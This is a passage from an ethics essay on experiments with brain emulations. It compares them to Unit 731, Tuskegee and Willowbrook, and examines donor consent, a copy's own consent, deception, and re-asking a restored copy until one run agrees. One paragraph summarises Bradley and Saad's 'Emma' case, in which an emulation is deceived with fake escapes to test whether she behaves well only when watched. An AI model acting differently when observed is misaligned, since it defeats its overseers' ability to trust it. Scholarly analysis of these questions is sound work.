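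The same answer is less effective for emulations. A laboratory testing an antidepressant needs the emulation to respond as its donor would, but it can claim without contradiction that the software responds without experiencing anything. That claim may well be wrong, but the examples of Sims and Beiglböck don't refute it.

### "Logs", "apes" and "instances"

Unit 731 was a Japanese army unit that developed biological weapons near Harbin, in occupied northeastern China, under the army surgeon Shiro Ishii. Its captives were mostly Chinese, with some Soviets, Mongolians and Koreans. Tsuchiya (2006) writes in *The Imperial Japanese Medical Atrocities and Its Enduring Legacy* that the staff called them *maruta*, meaning logs, and identified them only by number. Doctors infected them with plague, anthrax and other diseases to find the infectious dose, and cut some open alive to see how a disease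 was progressing. At least 3,000 people died there between 1940 and 1945.

Much of this first became public at a Soviet trial of twelve Japanese servicemen in Khabarovsk in December 1949, which the United States dismissed as communist propaganda. The testimony has held up well, and Tsuchiya notes that it agrees with a 1947 report by an American investigator, N. H. Fell, on the unit's weapons trials. *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities* (Yang and Wang, 2026) describes how historians first relied on the trial record and memoirs, and later checked them against archives in Japan, the United States and Russia.

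Ishii's researchers used a different word for their human subjects when they published. In 1944 a group including the unit's then commander reported in a Japanese pathology journal that it had injected an "ape" with ground-up mites and that the animal had developed a fever of 39.4 degrees. Tsuchiya points out that this is a normal temperature for an ape but a high fever for a human. One of the group later confessed to deadly experiments. A German paper from the period concealed even less. *Before thalidomide* describes how a reviewer for *The Lancet* noticed in 1943 that Erwin Ding, an SS doctor who ran the typhus station at the Buchenwald concentration camp, knew the exact day on which several hundred people had caught typhus. The reviewer left readers to work out how Ding knew.

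These words are weak evidence of what their users believed. In February 1941 Kazuharu Tanimura, another army surgeon, took eight Chinese captives into Inner Mongolia to practise battlefield medicine. In his log he recorded an intestinal operation on "living material No. 1" and the amputation of No. 3's left thigh. His team transfused captives with sheep's blood and blood from a corpse, and eventually shot or vivisected all eight. The same report contains the captives' names, the programme of a memorial service for them, and Tanimura's condolences, so he evidently knew that he had killed people.

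The unit could also extend the category to its own staff when that suited it. Yoshio Shinozuka, a former junior assistant, testified that his friend Mitsuo Hirakawa, a fellow junior assistant, became infected with plague. Their superiors put Hirakawa in the special prison and vivisected him.

Software engineers already speak of instances, rollbacks and deletion. Unlike "log", these words began innocently, and they accurately describe what happens to a file, so nobody should infer bad faith from a protocol that uses them. But they could still mislead an ethics board. One possible end to the example study could be described accurately as "We will delete 200 instances after the run" or as "200 copies that remember growing up, and that have spent four years in the laboratory, will stop for good". Both descriptions leave open whether the copies are conscious. A board that would approve the study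 under the first description but refuse it under the second would be relying on the wording for a judgment it should make itself.

### "They will die anyway"

Ishii's earliest subjects, from about 1933, were suspected spies and resisters whom the army intended to execute without trial. He and his colleagues thought it better to experiment on them first. In Vienna, the paediatrician Elmar Türk tested a tuberculosis vaccine on children from the university clinic, who then went to the Spiegelgrund institution. Staff there murdered them so that the researchers could compare the vaccine results with the state of the bodies, according to *Hans Asperger, National Socialism, and "race hygiene" in Nazi-era Vienna*.

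Saul Krugman, a respected American paediatrician, made a milder version of the argument. Beginning in the 1950s, he studied hepatitis at Willowbrook State School, a New York institution for mentally disabled children. More than 700 children took part, and researchers fed almost 100 of them live virus prepared from the stool of infected children. *Back to WHAT?* reports that in 1971 Krugman defended this partly on the ground that newly admitted children were very likely to catch hepatitis anyway, because it was so common at the school. His work helped to establish that there were two types of hepatitis and led to a crude vaccine.

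This kind of excuse requires that the harm was coming whatever the researchers did and that the experiment did not make it worse. Ishii's work met neither condition. Kiyoshi Kawashima, a division chief, testified at Khabarovsk that the unit nursed infected prisoners back to health and then infected them with something else, until they died. The unit's need for subjects also became a reason to send people there, and the military police delivered 400 to 600 captives a year under a system that existed for that purpose. The excuse also fails for the Vienna research, where murder was part of the method.

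Willowbrook comes closest to meeting the conditions, but the case is doubtful. The infection rate resulted from how New York State housed the children, and improving their living conditions was an alternative. Parents gave written consent, allegedly because that was how to get a child admitted. The researchers also knew less about the risks than their argument required. Cohen (2023), in *Dangerous Medicine*, a review of Sydney Halpern's history of American hepatitis experiments, notes that for most of the programme scientists had not yet distinguished the viruses. They were infecting people with a mixture of hepatitis A, B and C, and B and C can last for life.

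The excuse that the copies will be deleted anyway is worse than Krugman's, because only the laboratory would delete the copies in the example study, and it could pause and store them instead. Even if deletion were certain, each copy would first live through 1,500 days, and a bad four years would be just as bad if they were its last. The laboratory could make one argument that doesn't apply to the historical cases. A copy would never have existed without the study, whereas Ishii's prisoners and the children at Willowbrook did not owe their existence to the researchers. That might count for something if the copy's life were good on the whole, but it wouldn't excuse making that life worse than necessary.

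### Research presented as treatment

The Tuskegee researchers enrolled 399 men with syphilis, offered them free medical care and told them they were being treated for "bad blood". They hid the purpose of the study and withheld penicillin after it became available. *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005) reports that by the end of the study, 28 men had died of syphilis, 100 had related complications, 40 wives had been infected, and 19 children had been born with the disease. Other accounts put deaths from syphilis at possibly more than 100.

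*More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis* (White, 2020) corrects parts of the usual account. Some of the men did receive penicillin, and Black-run institutions, including the Tuskegee Institute and its hospital, coordinated local work on the study. White also defends "bad blood" as a term suited to the local culture. The phrase itself may be defensible, but using it was harmful because the doctors did not also explain that they intended to leave the disease untreated.

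An experiment can also be mistaken for treatment because of where it seems to take place. Carl Clauberg, who used a substance to seal women's fallopian tubes at Auschwitz, at first asked for his materials to be delivered to his own clinic at Königshütte. Weindling and colleagues observe that this made the experiments look like ordinary medicine with consenting patients.

A company could similarly describe an experiment on an emulation as maintenance, an upgrade or a bug fix. Changing a healthy emulation to see what happens closely resembles Tuskegee, and a board could look for the same signs. Unlike a doctor treating a patient, the researchers in the example study use a control group and will leave the edit in place whether or not it helps the copy.

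The comparison fails for an emulation that really is damaged, as early ones probably would be. If a copy started up confused and in pain, there would be no established way to repair it. Any repair would be an experiment, and refusing to experiment might be the worst option for the copy. Sims's patients were in a somewhat similar situation, with a miserable condition that had no reliable cure. He did eventually find one, which is the main point in his defence and has some force. But a woman can want a cure without agreeing to thirty operations, and because the women's owners decided, nobody had to find out when Anarcha would have stopped.

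### Rules that were already there

There is only limited historical evidence that the obvious remedy, writing emulations into the definition of a human subject, would be enough to protect them.

In 1931, before the Nazi camps existed, Germany's Interior Ministry issued a circular on new treatments and human experiments that prohibited experiments without consent and experiments on the dying. After the war, at the Doctors' Trial, which produced the Nuremberg Code, several defendants argued that no law or even informal statement separated legal from illegal experiments. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* notes that they argued this despite the circular. The court convicted 16 of the 23 defendants.

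Weindling and colleagues treat the camp doctors' experiments as part of mainstream German medicine, with support from the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, the country's leading research organisation, and from the country's main research fund. They reject the label "pseudo-science", which became common in the 1950s. Some of the people who ignored the 1931 circular were among those who should have known it best.

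The men at Tuskegee were free adults and American citizens. Each would have met every part of today's Common Rule definition of a human subject, including "living individual". In 1969, three years after the Public Health Service began to require ethical review of the research it funded, a government panel reviewed the study and let it continue. The study ended in 1972 because the press exposed it. The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973) judged the study ethically unjustified.

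The Guatemala researchers already knew the rules. A few years earlier, Cutler and some of his colleagues had sought prisoners' consent for a gonorrhoea study in Indiana. The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues concluded in *"Ethically Impossible" STD Research in Guatemala from 1946 to 1948* (2011) that the later work violated medical ethics even by standards that the researchers themselves recognised. Powell (2006) reports in *Cultural context in medical ethics* that Ishii even told new staff their work was "completely opposite" to a doctor's duty to cure disease.

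No regulator stopped the work in any of these cases. Military defeat ended the German and Japanese programmes. The public learned about Guatemala only in 2010, after the historian Susan Reverby found Cutler's papers in an archive. Emulation research would leave fewer accidental traces, because a laboratory could delete 200 copies and their restore points with one command. When Soviet troops advanced in August 1945, Unit 731 killed its remaining captives, burned the bodies and destroyed the main building with artillery to hide the evidence, and some documents still survived.

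Legal inclusion would still be worth having. The Doctors' Trial convicted people partly because those they harmed were undeniably human beings and could therefore be victims of a crime. If an emulation had no legal status, no one could be tried for abusing it, even after the harm was done.

### How much the analogy proves

The most serious problem with arguing from these cases is that the subjects were plainly people, and an emulation may not be. For the most part, the researchers knew their subjects were people, or could have known by looking, and went ahead anyway. Tanimura held a memorial service, Ishii knew what a doctor's duty was, and the Guatemala team asked permission in Indiana but not in Guatemala. A board that honestly doubts whether a program feels anything is in a different position, and it is unfair to suggest that its members resemble camp doctors.

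The usual reply is that people found it easy to be confident in denying others full personhood when they gained by it. Slaveholders got back women who could work. The US government, which had prosecuted the Nazi doctors, gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity in exchange for their data. Officials in Washington wrote in 1947 that the data's value to national security would "far outweigh" that of prosecution. Another American investigator, Edwin Hill, wrote that American laboratories could not produce such results themselves "because of scruples attached to human experimentation". Emulations would be valuable for much the same reason, so the people best placed to judge whether they matter would have a large stake in deciding that they don't.

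This supports a narrower conclusion than people sometimes draw from it. Let p again be the probability that the copies are conscious, as the board sees it. Let a be the chance that the laboratory would deny it if they were conscious, and b the chance that it would deny it if they weren't. After hearing the denial, the board's probability should be

p′ = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If a laboratory would say "they feel nothing" whether or not the copies felt anything, its denial is not evidence either way. A board that put the probability that the copies feel something at 0.1 should keep it at 0.1. Suppose instead that an independent expert would deny consciousness 90 percent of the time if the copies felt nothing, but only 30 percent of the time if they felt something. That expert's denial would lower the board's estimate from 0.1 to about 0.036. So a board should more or less ignore the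 laboratory's assurances, but it has no reason to raise its estimate because of them.

A list of past abuses also cannot show how often denials of this kind are mistaken, because it includes only cases where the denial was wrong. It leaves out, for example, people's confident denials that bacteria, looms and pocket calculators have feelings, often made while profiting from them. Past abuses do show how bad the mistakes can be and how long they can last, which is a reason to examine the consequences of being wrong carefully even when p is low.

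Self-interest may also lead people to claim that an emulation is conscious. Someone who paid for a scan in the hope of surviving death would badly want this to be true, and the company that sold the scan would have a commercial reason to agree.

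## Consent given by the brain donor before scanning

Someone who hopes to survive death as an emulation will probably sign almost any form the scanning company offers. The laboratory would then like to treat that signature as permission for whatever it does to the copies. American law might permit much of this, because it classifies a scan as tissue or data. Ethically, however, the signature can authorise only the scan and, more doubtfully, the first start-up of the emulation, not experiments on the copies.

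### What a donor can sign today

In the United States, people leave their brains to research under the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted in some version. An adult makes the gift through a donor card, a will or a registry, and it takes effect at death. The donor can revoke it while alive, but relatives generally can't revoke it afterwards. The Act permits gifts for research and doesn't require anyone to tell the donor what the research will be.

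An anatomical gift suits a destructive scan well. *Biostasis* reports no jurisdiction that lets a preservation team start work before a professional has pronounced legal death. A person who ticked "research" at 30 might therefore have authorised a scan at 80. But the donor gave only tissue, and was probably picturing a dissection. The gift contains no terms about a person someone might make from that tissue.

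The Common Rule allows living donors to give broad consent, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) limits to storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable information or samples collected for another purpose. If the laboratory made the scans for the example study, broad consent would not cover that study, and any living donor would have to give ordinary informed consent. Broad consent might cover a second laboratory's use of the stored scans a year later.

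A broad consent form must describe the permitted types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect them. It must also warn donors that they might have refused some of the studies if they had known the details. Storage and use can continue indefinitely. If a donor refuses broad consent, an ethics board can't later waive the consent requirement for that donor's material.

Broad consent also reduces review. According to guidance from an HHS advisory committee, later research on the stored material can be exempt from most of the rule if, among other conditions, the donor gave broad consent. Since US law would probably classify an emulation as information about its donor, a living donor's signature could reduce scrutiny of experiments on the copies. The board might check only that the donor had agreed to memory research, and even that check would end when the donor died.

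Some institutions avoid broad consent. The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* page says its ethics board has no plans to use it, partly because investigators would need a sophisticated system to track what each person had agreed to. The Congressional Research Service (2017) describes two older alternatives, which are to contact donors again for consent or to remove identifiers from the material. Removing identifiers would hardly work for an emulation that remembers its identity.

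Advance directives for research come closest to what a laboratory would want. A person who expects dementia uses one to agree to studies done after they can no longer consent. The Common Rule doesn't mention these directives. It accepts consent from the subject or a "legally authorized representative", so in much of the United States a directive serves mainly as guidance for the representative. Germany went further and amended its medicines law in 2016 to let adults agree in advance to some drug trials that would benefit only other people with the same disease. Even there, researchers must respect a clear refusal at the time of the trial.

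A research directive takes effect when its writer loses the capacity to decide. An emulation of a competent donor should wake with that capacity intact, so the directive would never take effect. The copies with edited working memory might be an exception, since some could become unable to follow an explanation. But the copy itself, rather than the donor, should write that directive, on the day before the edit.

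### If the emulation is the donor

One argument for applying the donor's consent to the emulation is that they are the same person. The Terasem Movement, founded by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, has run a long experiment based on this assumption. Participants assemble a "mindfile" of recordings, writings and answers to personality questions. Terasem hypothesizes that future software, which it calls mindware, could turn a detailed enough mindfile into a conscious version of the participant. On its consent form, Terasem asks participants whether they agree to be revived as a "cyber consciousness" and, separately, whether they agree to be transferred later into a regenerated body.

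No mindfile has become conscious, and Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025) was still carrying an article on how far the project had progressed. A mindfile, like a diary, could support only a simulation, not an emulation. Still, Terasem deserves credit for asking explicitly about revival, which no anatomical gift form does.

Rothblatt defends consent given before scanning in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. She argues that a "mindclone" and its biological original are one person, so any pain the mindclone feels happens to someone who agreed to it. She compares mindcloning to plastic surgery, arguing that if a person may authorise twenty-two operations on their own face, they may also authorise a second version of themselves.

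The comparison with surgery fails when the original survives. A surgical patient who signs the form is the only person who wakes up with the new face. In the example study, a living donor could sign, be scanned by some future harmless method and go home, while twenty copies spent four subjective years in the laboratory. The donor and the copies would all remember signing, but the ten people whose working memory was edited would all be copies.

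There is also a logical problem. Call the donor D and two of the copies C₁ and C₂. If each copy is the donor, then

C₁ = D and C₂ = D, so C₁ = C₂

But once the researchers edit C₁, its memory is impaired while C₂'s is normal, so they can't be the same person, and at least one of them is not the donor. Both came from the same scan in the same way, so there is no good reason to say that one of them is the donor rather than the other.

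In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considered a biological version of this case, in which surgeons divide his brain and put each half into a new body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. He concluded that he could not be both of them, but that division would be nothing like ordinary death, because psychological continuity is what matters in survival and he would have it with both. On this view, a donor has reason to care about all twenty copies almost as if they were future selves.

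But caring about someone doesn't give you authority over them. Parfit thought we shouldn't do to our future selves what would be wrong to do to other people. If he was right, even a very close psychological connection wouldn't justify a harmful experiment.

In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers argues both for and against the view that an emulation would be the same person as the donor. If a scan left him alive, the emulation would seem to be somebody else, and destroying his brain wouldn't change that. So an emulation made by a destructive scan would be somebody else too. But he would plausibly survive having his brain gradually replaced, at one percent a month. It is hard to see why doing the same thing in a few minutes should kill him, and a replacement that fast looks much like a destructive scan. Chalmers leaves the question open, but an ethics board that made consent depend on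 identity would have to answer it. The board might find that the donor's signature bound the emulation only if the donor was dead.

A review board can mostly avoid deciding whether the copy is the same person as the donor, because even if it is, the donor's consent would give a laboratory only limited permission. A research subject may stop taking part at any time. If the copy is the donor, it has the donor's right to withdraw as well as the donor's consent, so that consent would hold only until the copy refused to continue.

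A laboratory might ask the donor to waive in advance the right to withdraw. Parfit describes a similar case, in which a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals signs away the estates he will inherit and makes his wife promise not to release him if he later changes his mind. Many readers feel that she should keep the promise even when her middle-aged husband begs her not to. But a donor who made such a promise would be giving away 1,500 days of somebody's experience rather than land, and none of the three codes would let a subject do that irrevocably.

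### If the emulation is somebody new

If each copy is instead a new person with the donor's memories, the donor is at most a proxy, like a parent who agrees to treatment for a newborn. Rothblatt also makes this argument, as an alternative to the first. She says that a guardian or an ethics board could consent for a mind that doesn't exist yet, provided they put that mind's interests ahead of the experiment's success.

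Donors might not pass that test. Many would volunteer because they wanted the research to succeed or hoped to live on through the copy. Someone who wants a copy to exist almost regardless of the consequences is a poor judge of how much it should have to endure.

Proxies also have limited powers. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, people who can't consent may take part only if the research is likely to benefit them personally or involves minimal risk and burden. US rules for research on children are a little looser. When a study offers a child no direct benefit, parents can accept at most a minor increase over minimal risk, and only if the study is likely to produce vital knowledge about the child's own condition. Impairing a healthy copy's working memory to study the effects would fail both tests, unless one counts existence as the benefit. The donor's consent would therefore not authorise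 the central procedure of the example study.

In *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research*, Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that if a future brain organoid could suffer, the cell donor's consent would not justify the suffering, because consent justifies only risks to the person who gives it. They compare this with putting human cells into laboratory animals, where the human donor's consent has never settled how researchers may treat the animal. Organoids today are no bigger than a pea, and nearly all scientists think they feel nothing.

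They add that a donor can do wrong by consenting. Someone who gives cells to a project that makes no provision for the organoids' welfare becomes complicit in whatever happens to the organoids. So researchers should ask for consent to each specific project, explain the uncertainty about consciousness, and tell donors what precautions will protect the organoids. This reasoning applies easily to emulations if copies are new people, but poorly if they are not, because an organoid has none of the donor's memories and could never claim to be the donor.

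### What cell donors want to know

Evidence about real donors is limited but useful. For *Breeding brains?* (2020), Haselager, Boers and colleagues interviewed 28 Dutch patients and members of the public about brain organoids. Many were willing to donate cells if researchers gave them enough information. When asked to imagine a conscious organoid, some objected only to advanced mental abilities and others to consciousness of any kind. They worried about misuse, the organoid's welfare and what it would mean for human uniqueness.

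In a larger survey, reported in *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research*, Kataoka, Koike and Sawai (2025) questioned 326 people online, 91 percent of whom had never heard of brain organoids.

| Response | Donating to organoid research, with the study explained | Donating to an institution that decides the use itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Willing | 12% | 15% |
| It depends | 64% | 37% |
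| Unwilling | 24% | 36% |
| Don't know | not offered | 13% |

Under broad consent, the share who were simply willing barely changed, but more people refused outright, most often because they wanted to know what the research was. Purpose also mattered a great deal, with 68 percent willing to give cells to develop treatments but only 42 percent for basic research. The example study, which edits memory to see how memory works, is closer to basic research.

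Support for broad consent varied in other studies. In one set of American interviews, all 67 people accepted it for brain organoids if the purpose was medical. At workshops in Italy, Greece and Denmark, only 7 of 51 participants supported it without restrictions. The framing of the question probably explains some of the difference. The Japanese survey recruited from a crowdsourcing site and stressed that organoids might be made without the donor's knowledge, so its 36 percent shouldn't be read as a national figure.

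*Human cerebral organoids* found that researchers disagreed sharply over how detailed a donor's consent should be, and warned of a mismatch with public expectations. Some donors also want to rule out particular uses. *Organoids*, a review of the ethical literature, cites respondents who thought nobody should be allowed to use organoids for human enhancement. An emulation would presumably raise stronger feelings than a pea-sized organoid, so a consent form that said only "research" would probably mislead many donors.

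### Consent that ends at the first start-up

A narrower position gives the donor authority only over whether to run the scan. It doesn't require the donor and the emulation to be the same person, or the donor to be the emulation's guardian. Somebody has to make this decision, and the emulation can't, because it is only a file until it is run. The donor is the obvious person to decide, since the scan contains the donor's memories and secrets. Once a copy is awake, it can speak for itself and the donor's authority over it ends, so any experiment then needs the copy's own consent.

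*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018), a proposal on whom to emulate first, describes a thorough consent process for donors. It starts from the Declaration of Helsinki and borrows from astronaut selection and the Human Genome Project. Volunteers aged 21 to 65 would live with the research team for as long as the budget allowed, partly so that anyone with doubts could drop out before the scan. They would have to prove that they understood the consent form. Staff and their relatives could not volunteer, because they might feel pressure to do so. Feygin and colleagues also suggest extending informed consent to the donor's family, whose private lives the emulation would remember.

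This preparation improves the donor's decision, but the decision is still only the donor's. Feygin and colleagues themselves ask whether an emulation would be legally bound by a contract between the donor and the researchers "that it had no part in signing", and leave the question open. They also foresee a donor who regrets the decision but can't have the emulation switched off, because by then ethical rules protect it.

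The weak point of the start-up position is that the first start-up may be the most dangerous moment, since early emulations would probably be damaged. Wolfson (2026), in *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research*, describes the same problem for AI systems, since finding out whether a system is conscious takes experiments that may harm it if it is. Rothblatt proposes building reasoning, feeling and memory as separate modules, and connecting a small part of them for a very short time before asking a board for permission to do more. That can't work for a scanned brain, where everything is mixed together in one state from the first step. But a laboratory can keep the first run short, watch for distress and pause the emulation.

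The three positions lead to different conclusions when a donor is still alive or when copies disagree. For example, after an explanation, twelve of one donor's copies might accept the memory edit and eight might refuse.

| Position | If the donor is alive and objects to the study | If twelve copies accept and eight refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies are the donor | The donor has withdrawn, yet copies who are also the donor may want to continue | One person has both agreed and refused |
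| Copies are new people, with the donor as proxy | The objection counts only for copies that can't yet decide | The laboratory may edit only copies among the twelve |
| Donor's consent ends at start-up | The donor can stop further start-ups, but can't decide for copies already running | The laboratory may edit only copies among the twelve |

A majority vote among the copies, which a laboratory that held the same-person view might propose, would be a strange form of consent. Nobody would let twelve identical siblings volunteer the other eight for brain surgery, and eight outvoted copies would have just as much to lose. The start-up position gives the most workable answers, and a board can adopt it without deciding whether Parfit was right.

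### Henrietta Lacks and unforeseen uses

In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took a sample of Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without asking whether they could use it for research. She died that October, aged 31. Her cells, unlike earlier human samples, kept dividing in the laboratory. Researchers used the line, called HeLa, to test the polio vaccine, and companies sold it around the world. Her family found out only in the 1970s.

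The doctors should have asked Henrietta Lacks for consent, but a signed form would have solved less than people tend to think. In 2013 scientists published the HeLa genome, which exposed genetic information about Lacks's living relatives. No form from 1951 could have mentioned genome sequencing, because nobody yet knew the structure of DNA. The US National Institutes of Health eventually agreed with the family to restrict access to the sequence and put relatives on the group that reviews requests, which gave them a say that no original form would have provided.

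A brain scan could outlast its donor, as Henrietta Lacks's cells did, and later users could put it to uses the first laboratory didn't foresee. The law would probably favour those users. Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024), in *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, note that researchers and their institutions own the organoids, not the cell donors, although some donors feel a personal connection to them. Researchers couldn't ask Lacks about the HeLa genome, but they could ask an emulation what its donor would have thought of a new use. Its answer would be good evidence of the donor's wishes, though after a few years in the laboratory it would also reflect the emulation's own opinion.

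### A donor form for the example study

The form below follows the start-up position and assumes the copies may be conscious. It would supplement the standard information on risks, benefits and contacts. A board would want a lawyer to tighten the wording.

1. **What the laboratory will make.** "The laboratory will make up to twenty copies from my scan. Each will remember my life and may remember signing this form. Nobody knows whether they will be conscious. The laboratory will treat them as if they are."
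2. **The scan.** "If the scan destroys my brain, it will take place only after my legal death. Nobody connected with the study will take part in decisions about my medical care."
3. **First start-up.** "I authorise the laboratory to start one copy for no more than an hour of subjective time, to tell it where it is and to pause it if it is in serious distress. The laboratory may start the others only if that goes well."
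4. **The experiment.** "I do not consent for any copy to the memory edit, to serving as a control or to 1,500 days in the study. I have recorded my own opinion of the study, and the laboratory may show it to the copies but may not use it to overrule them."
5. **Disagreement.** "Each copy decides for itself. Neither I nor a majority of copies can consent for another copy."
6. **Other uses.** "The laboratory may not make more copies, sell or lend the scan, or use it for interrogation, military work or commercial labour. While I am alive, any new study needs my permission before it uses the scan. After my death, it needs the permission of the person I name here and of an ethics board."
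7. **Changing my mind.** "I can withdraw the scan at any time before the first start-up. After that I can forbid further start-ups, but I can't order the laboratory to delete a copy."
8. **Private matters.** "I have listed subjects that researchers may not ask the copies about. The laboratory has offered to speak to the people closest to me, because the copies will know things about them."
9. **Money and liability.** "The laboratory has told me whether it expects to profit and whether I or my estate will share in that. I have not released it from liability for negligence, and nothing here makes a copy its property."

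Clause 4 would be the hardest for a laboratory to accept, because the laboratory could pay for ten scans and then find that most of the copies refuse the edit. It could reduce that risk by choosing donors who, after long preparation, say they would accept the edit themselves. Their copies would start out with the same opinion, but people often feel differently about a procedure when they are about to undergo it.

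Clause 7 may trouble donors more, because some would want the power to end a copy's life out of kindness if it turned out to be miserable. The form could let them record that wish for a copy too damaged to express any preference, much as people do in a living will. The wish shouldn't apply to a copy that can express a preference, because a donor with the power to delete such a copy could also use it for selfish reasons, such as punishing the copy for revealing an affair.

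## Consent given by the emulation itself

Once a copy is awake, the laboratory needs that copy's own agreement before making any edits, whatever the donor signed. The codes broadly agree that consent is valid when the subject has the relevant information, understands it, chooses freely and can stop. A healthy copy of a competent adult could probably understand the information and make a decision. But the laboratory controls everything the copy sees and can return it to a moment before it refused and ask again, so it could obtain consent that appears valid but means very little.

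Feygin and colleagues argue that the Declaration of Helsinki would cover research on an emulation as research on identifiable human data, but the right to consent to the use of data belongs to the person the data came from. The emulation has its own right to consent only if an ethics board treats it as a participant.

### What the laboratory has to tell a copy

A newly started copy remembers the donor's life up to shortly before the scan, so it will probably take itself for the donor. Any consent it gave while believing this would be consent to a different study. The Nuremberg Code lists details that a subject must be told, and the Code of Federal Regulations also requires telling subjects whatever a reasonable person would want to know before deciding. In the example study, that would include at least the following.

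| Topic | Existing requirement | What the copy would hear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it is | Nature of the experiment | It is an emulation, and the donor is dead or living elsewhere |
| Other copies | Approximate number of subjects | There are 200 copies, 19 of them from the same donor as this one |
| Running speed | Expected duration | The study lasts 30 days outside and 1,500 days for the copy |
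| The edit | Procedures and risks, including unforeseeable ones | It has an even chance of an edit to its working memory, with unknown effects over four years |
| Saving and deletion | Consequences of withdrawing; when investigators may end participation themselves | When the laboratory saves restore points, who may start them, and what happens on day 30 |

US rules require investigators to tell subjects how many people are in a study only "when appropriate", and few people in an ordinary trial care whether they are one of 200 or one of 300. An emulation that is one of twenty copies would care a great deal, because the other nineteen know its secrets and may claim the same house and husband. Sandberg asks in Live Science whether a contract binds both parties after one signatory becomes two, and whether copies start with equal shares of the original's property. Nobody can answer either question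 yet, and the laboratory should tell the copy that.

An emulation's running speed affects how easily it can talk with other people. At 50 times normal speed, it would experience one minute of a husband's speech on the telephone as 50 minutes, and if he answered a letter the next day, it would wait about seven weeks for the reply. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can deal with the rest of society. The consent conversation has the same problem, since no human researcher can talk at that speed. The laboratory would have to use an automated interviewer or slow the copy down for an hour. Slowing it down seems clearly better, because the Nuremberg Code makes the people running the experiment personally responsible for the quality of consent.

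Speed also affects the duty to tell subjects about significant new findings. If one copy developed panic attacks after the edit, then for each day the staff took to tell the others, those copies would go 50 days without information that might have led them to leave.

An unedited copy should understand the study as well as its donor would, and the laboratory can check by asking the copy to explain it back. Copies with an edited working memory may not, so the laboratory should retest them regularly, give them short written explanations, and accept a clear objection even from a copy that fails the test.

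### Deception in a simulated world

The Common Rule allows some deception. A board can let researchers omit or alter parts of the consent information if the study carries no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done otherwise, and does not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must explain afterwards. A surprise memory test easily meets these conditions, but editing someone's working memory would not. The Nuremberg Code is stricter. Point 1, as Shuster reprints it, excludes "fraud" and "deceit" without exception, so a literal reading would forbid even the surprise test.

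People deceived in an experiment tend to find out, because they can compare notes with friends or read the published paper. An emulation gets every sight and sound from the laboratory's computer, so it has nothing independent to check them against. The laboratory could forge a letter, a calendar or a whole street. If the emulation noticed a mistake, the laboratory could restore it to an earlier state, erasing its memory of the discovery, then correct the mistake and try again.

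In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company repeatedly makes her believe she has escaped into the real world and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It also finds that she does office work best when she thinks she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday.

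The company has a serious reason for some of this deception. Emma might behave well only because she knows that people are watching, and deceiving her is a way to find out. Bradley and Saad reply that one can object to lying on this scale, mostly for somebody else's benefit, without thinking all lying is wrong. The researchers in the example study lack even the company's reason, since they can measure working memory without pretending that the laboratory is somewhere else.

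Tests that do need deception could follow the Common Rule's exemption for brief, harmless behavioural studies, which allows researchers to mislead adults who have agreed to it in advance. A copy could agree to the same thing, provided that the laboratory never misled it about what it was, whether it could stop or what would happen to it afterwards. The copy would also have to remember the later explanation. If the laboratory explained everything on Tuesday and then restarted the copy from a state saved on Monday, the running copy would still be deceived.

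A donor might try to protect a future copy by agreeing on a password with a friend, who would give it to the copy only after inspecting the laboratory. This would work only once, because the laboratory could overhear the password, restore the copy to an earlier state, and use the password itself.

### Asking until one run agrees

Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should put an AI capable of informed consent to work without that consent. They add that consent isn't always enough, particularly if someone has engineered it. A laboratory can use restore points to engineer consent without changing anything in the copy's mind. If the copy refuses, the laboratory can load the state it saved before the conversation and ask again, and the new run won't remember the refusal.

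Let q be the probability that any one run agrees. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one agreement in n runs is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.2 and ten runs, P = 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.

| Chance that one run agrees | Chance of at least one agreement in ten runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
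| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |

At 50 times normal speed, an automated interviewer could hold 299 hour-long conversations, one after another, in about six hours of calendar time.

The formula assumes that the runs vary and are independent. An emulation with no randomness, started from the same state and given the same inputs, would give the same answer every time, so the laboratory would have to vary the conversation. If the runs are not independent, the chance of getting consent can be lower than the formula predicts. Suppose there is an even chance that the copy would never agree and an even chance that each run would agree with probability 0.4. The average probability per run is still 0.2, but at least one of ten runs now ends in agreement only about half the time. However, a laboratory that learned from each refusal which arguments to drop would do better than the formula predicts.

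Selection spoils the tenth run's consent, even if that consent, taken alone, might be calm, informed and free of threats. The problem is much the same when a drug company runs ten trials and publishes the one that worked. Suppose a reluctant copy has q = 0.2 and a willing one has q = 0.9. If the laboratory asks once, the willing copy is 4.5 times as likely to say yes, so a yes is decent evidence of willingness. If the laboratory may ask up to ten times, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and a board that sees only the final answer learns almost nothing about the copy's willingness.

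Restarting an emulation that refuses and asking it again differs from asking a person twice, because the person remembers the first request and can become annoyed or leave. It also differs from the case allowed earlier, in which a laboratory edits the twelve copies out of twenty that accept. There, the eight refusals stand, and the laboratory still has to provide for those eight copies. Restarting removes the refusal and, if each run is a separate person, the person who refused.

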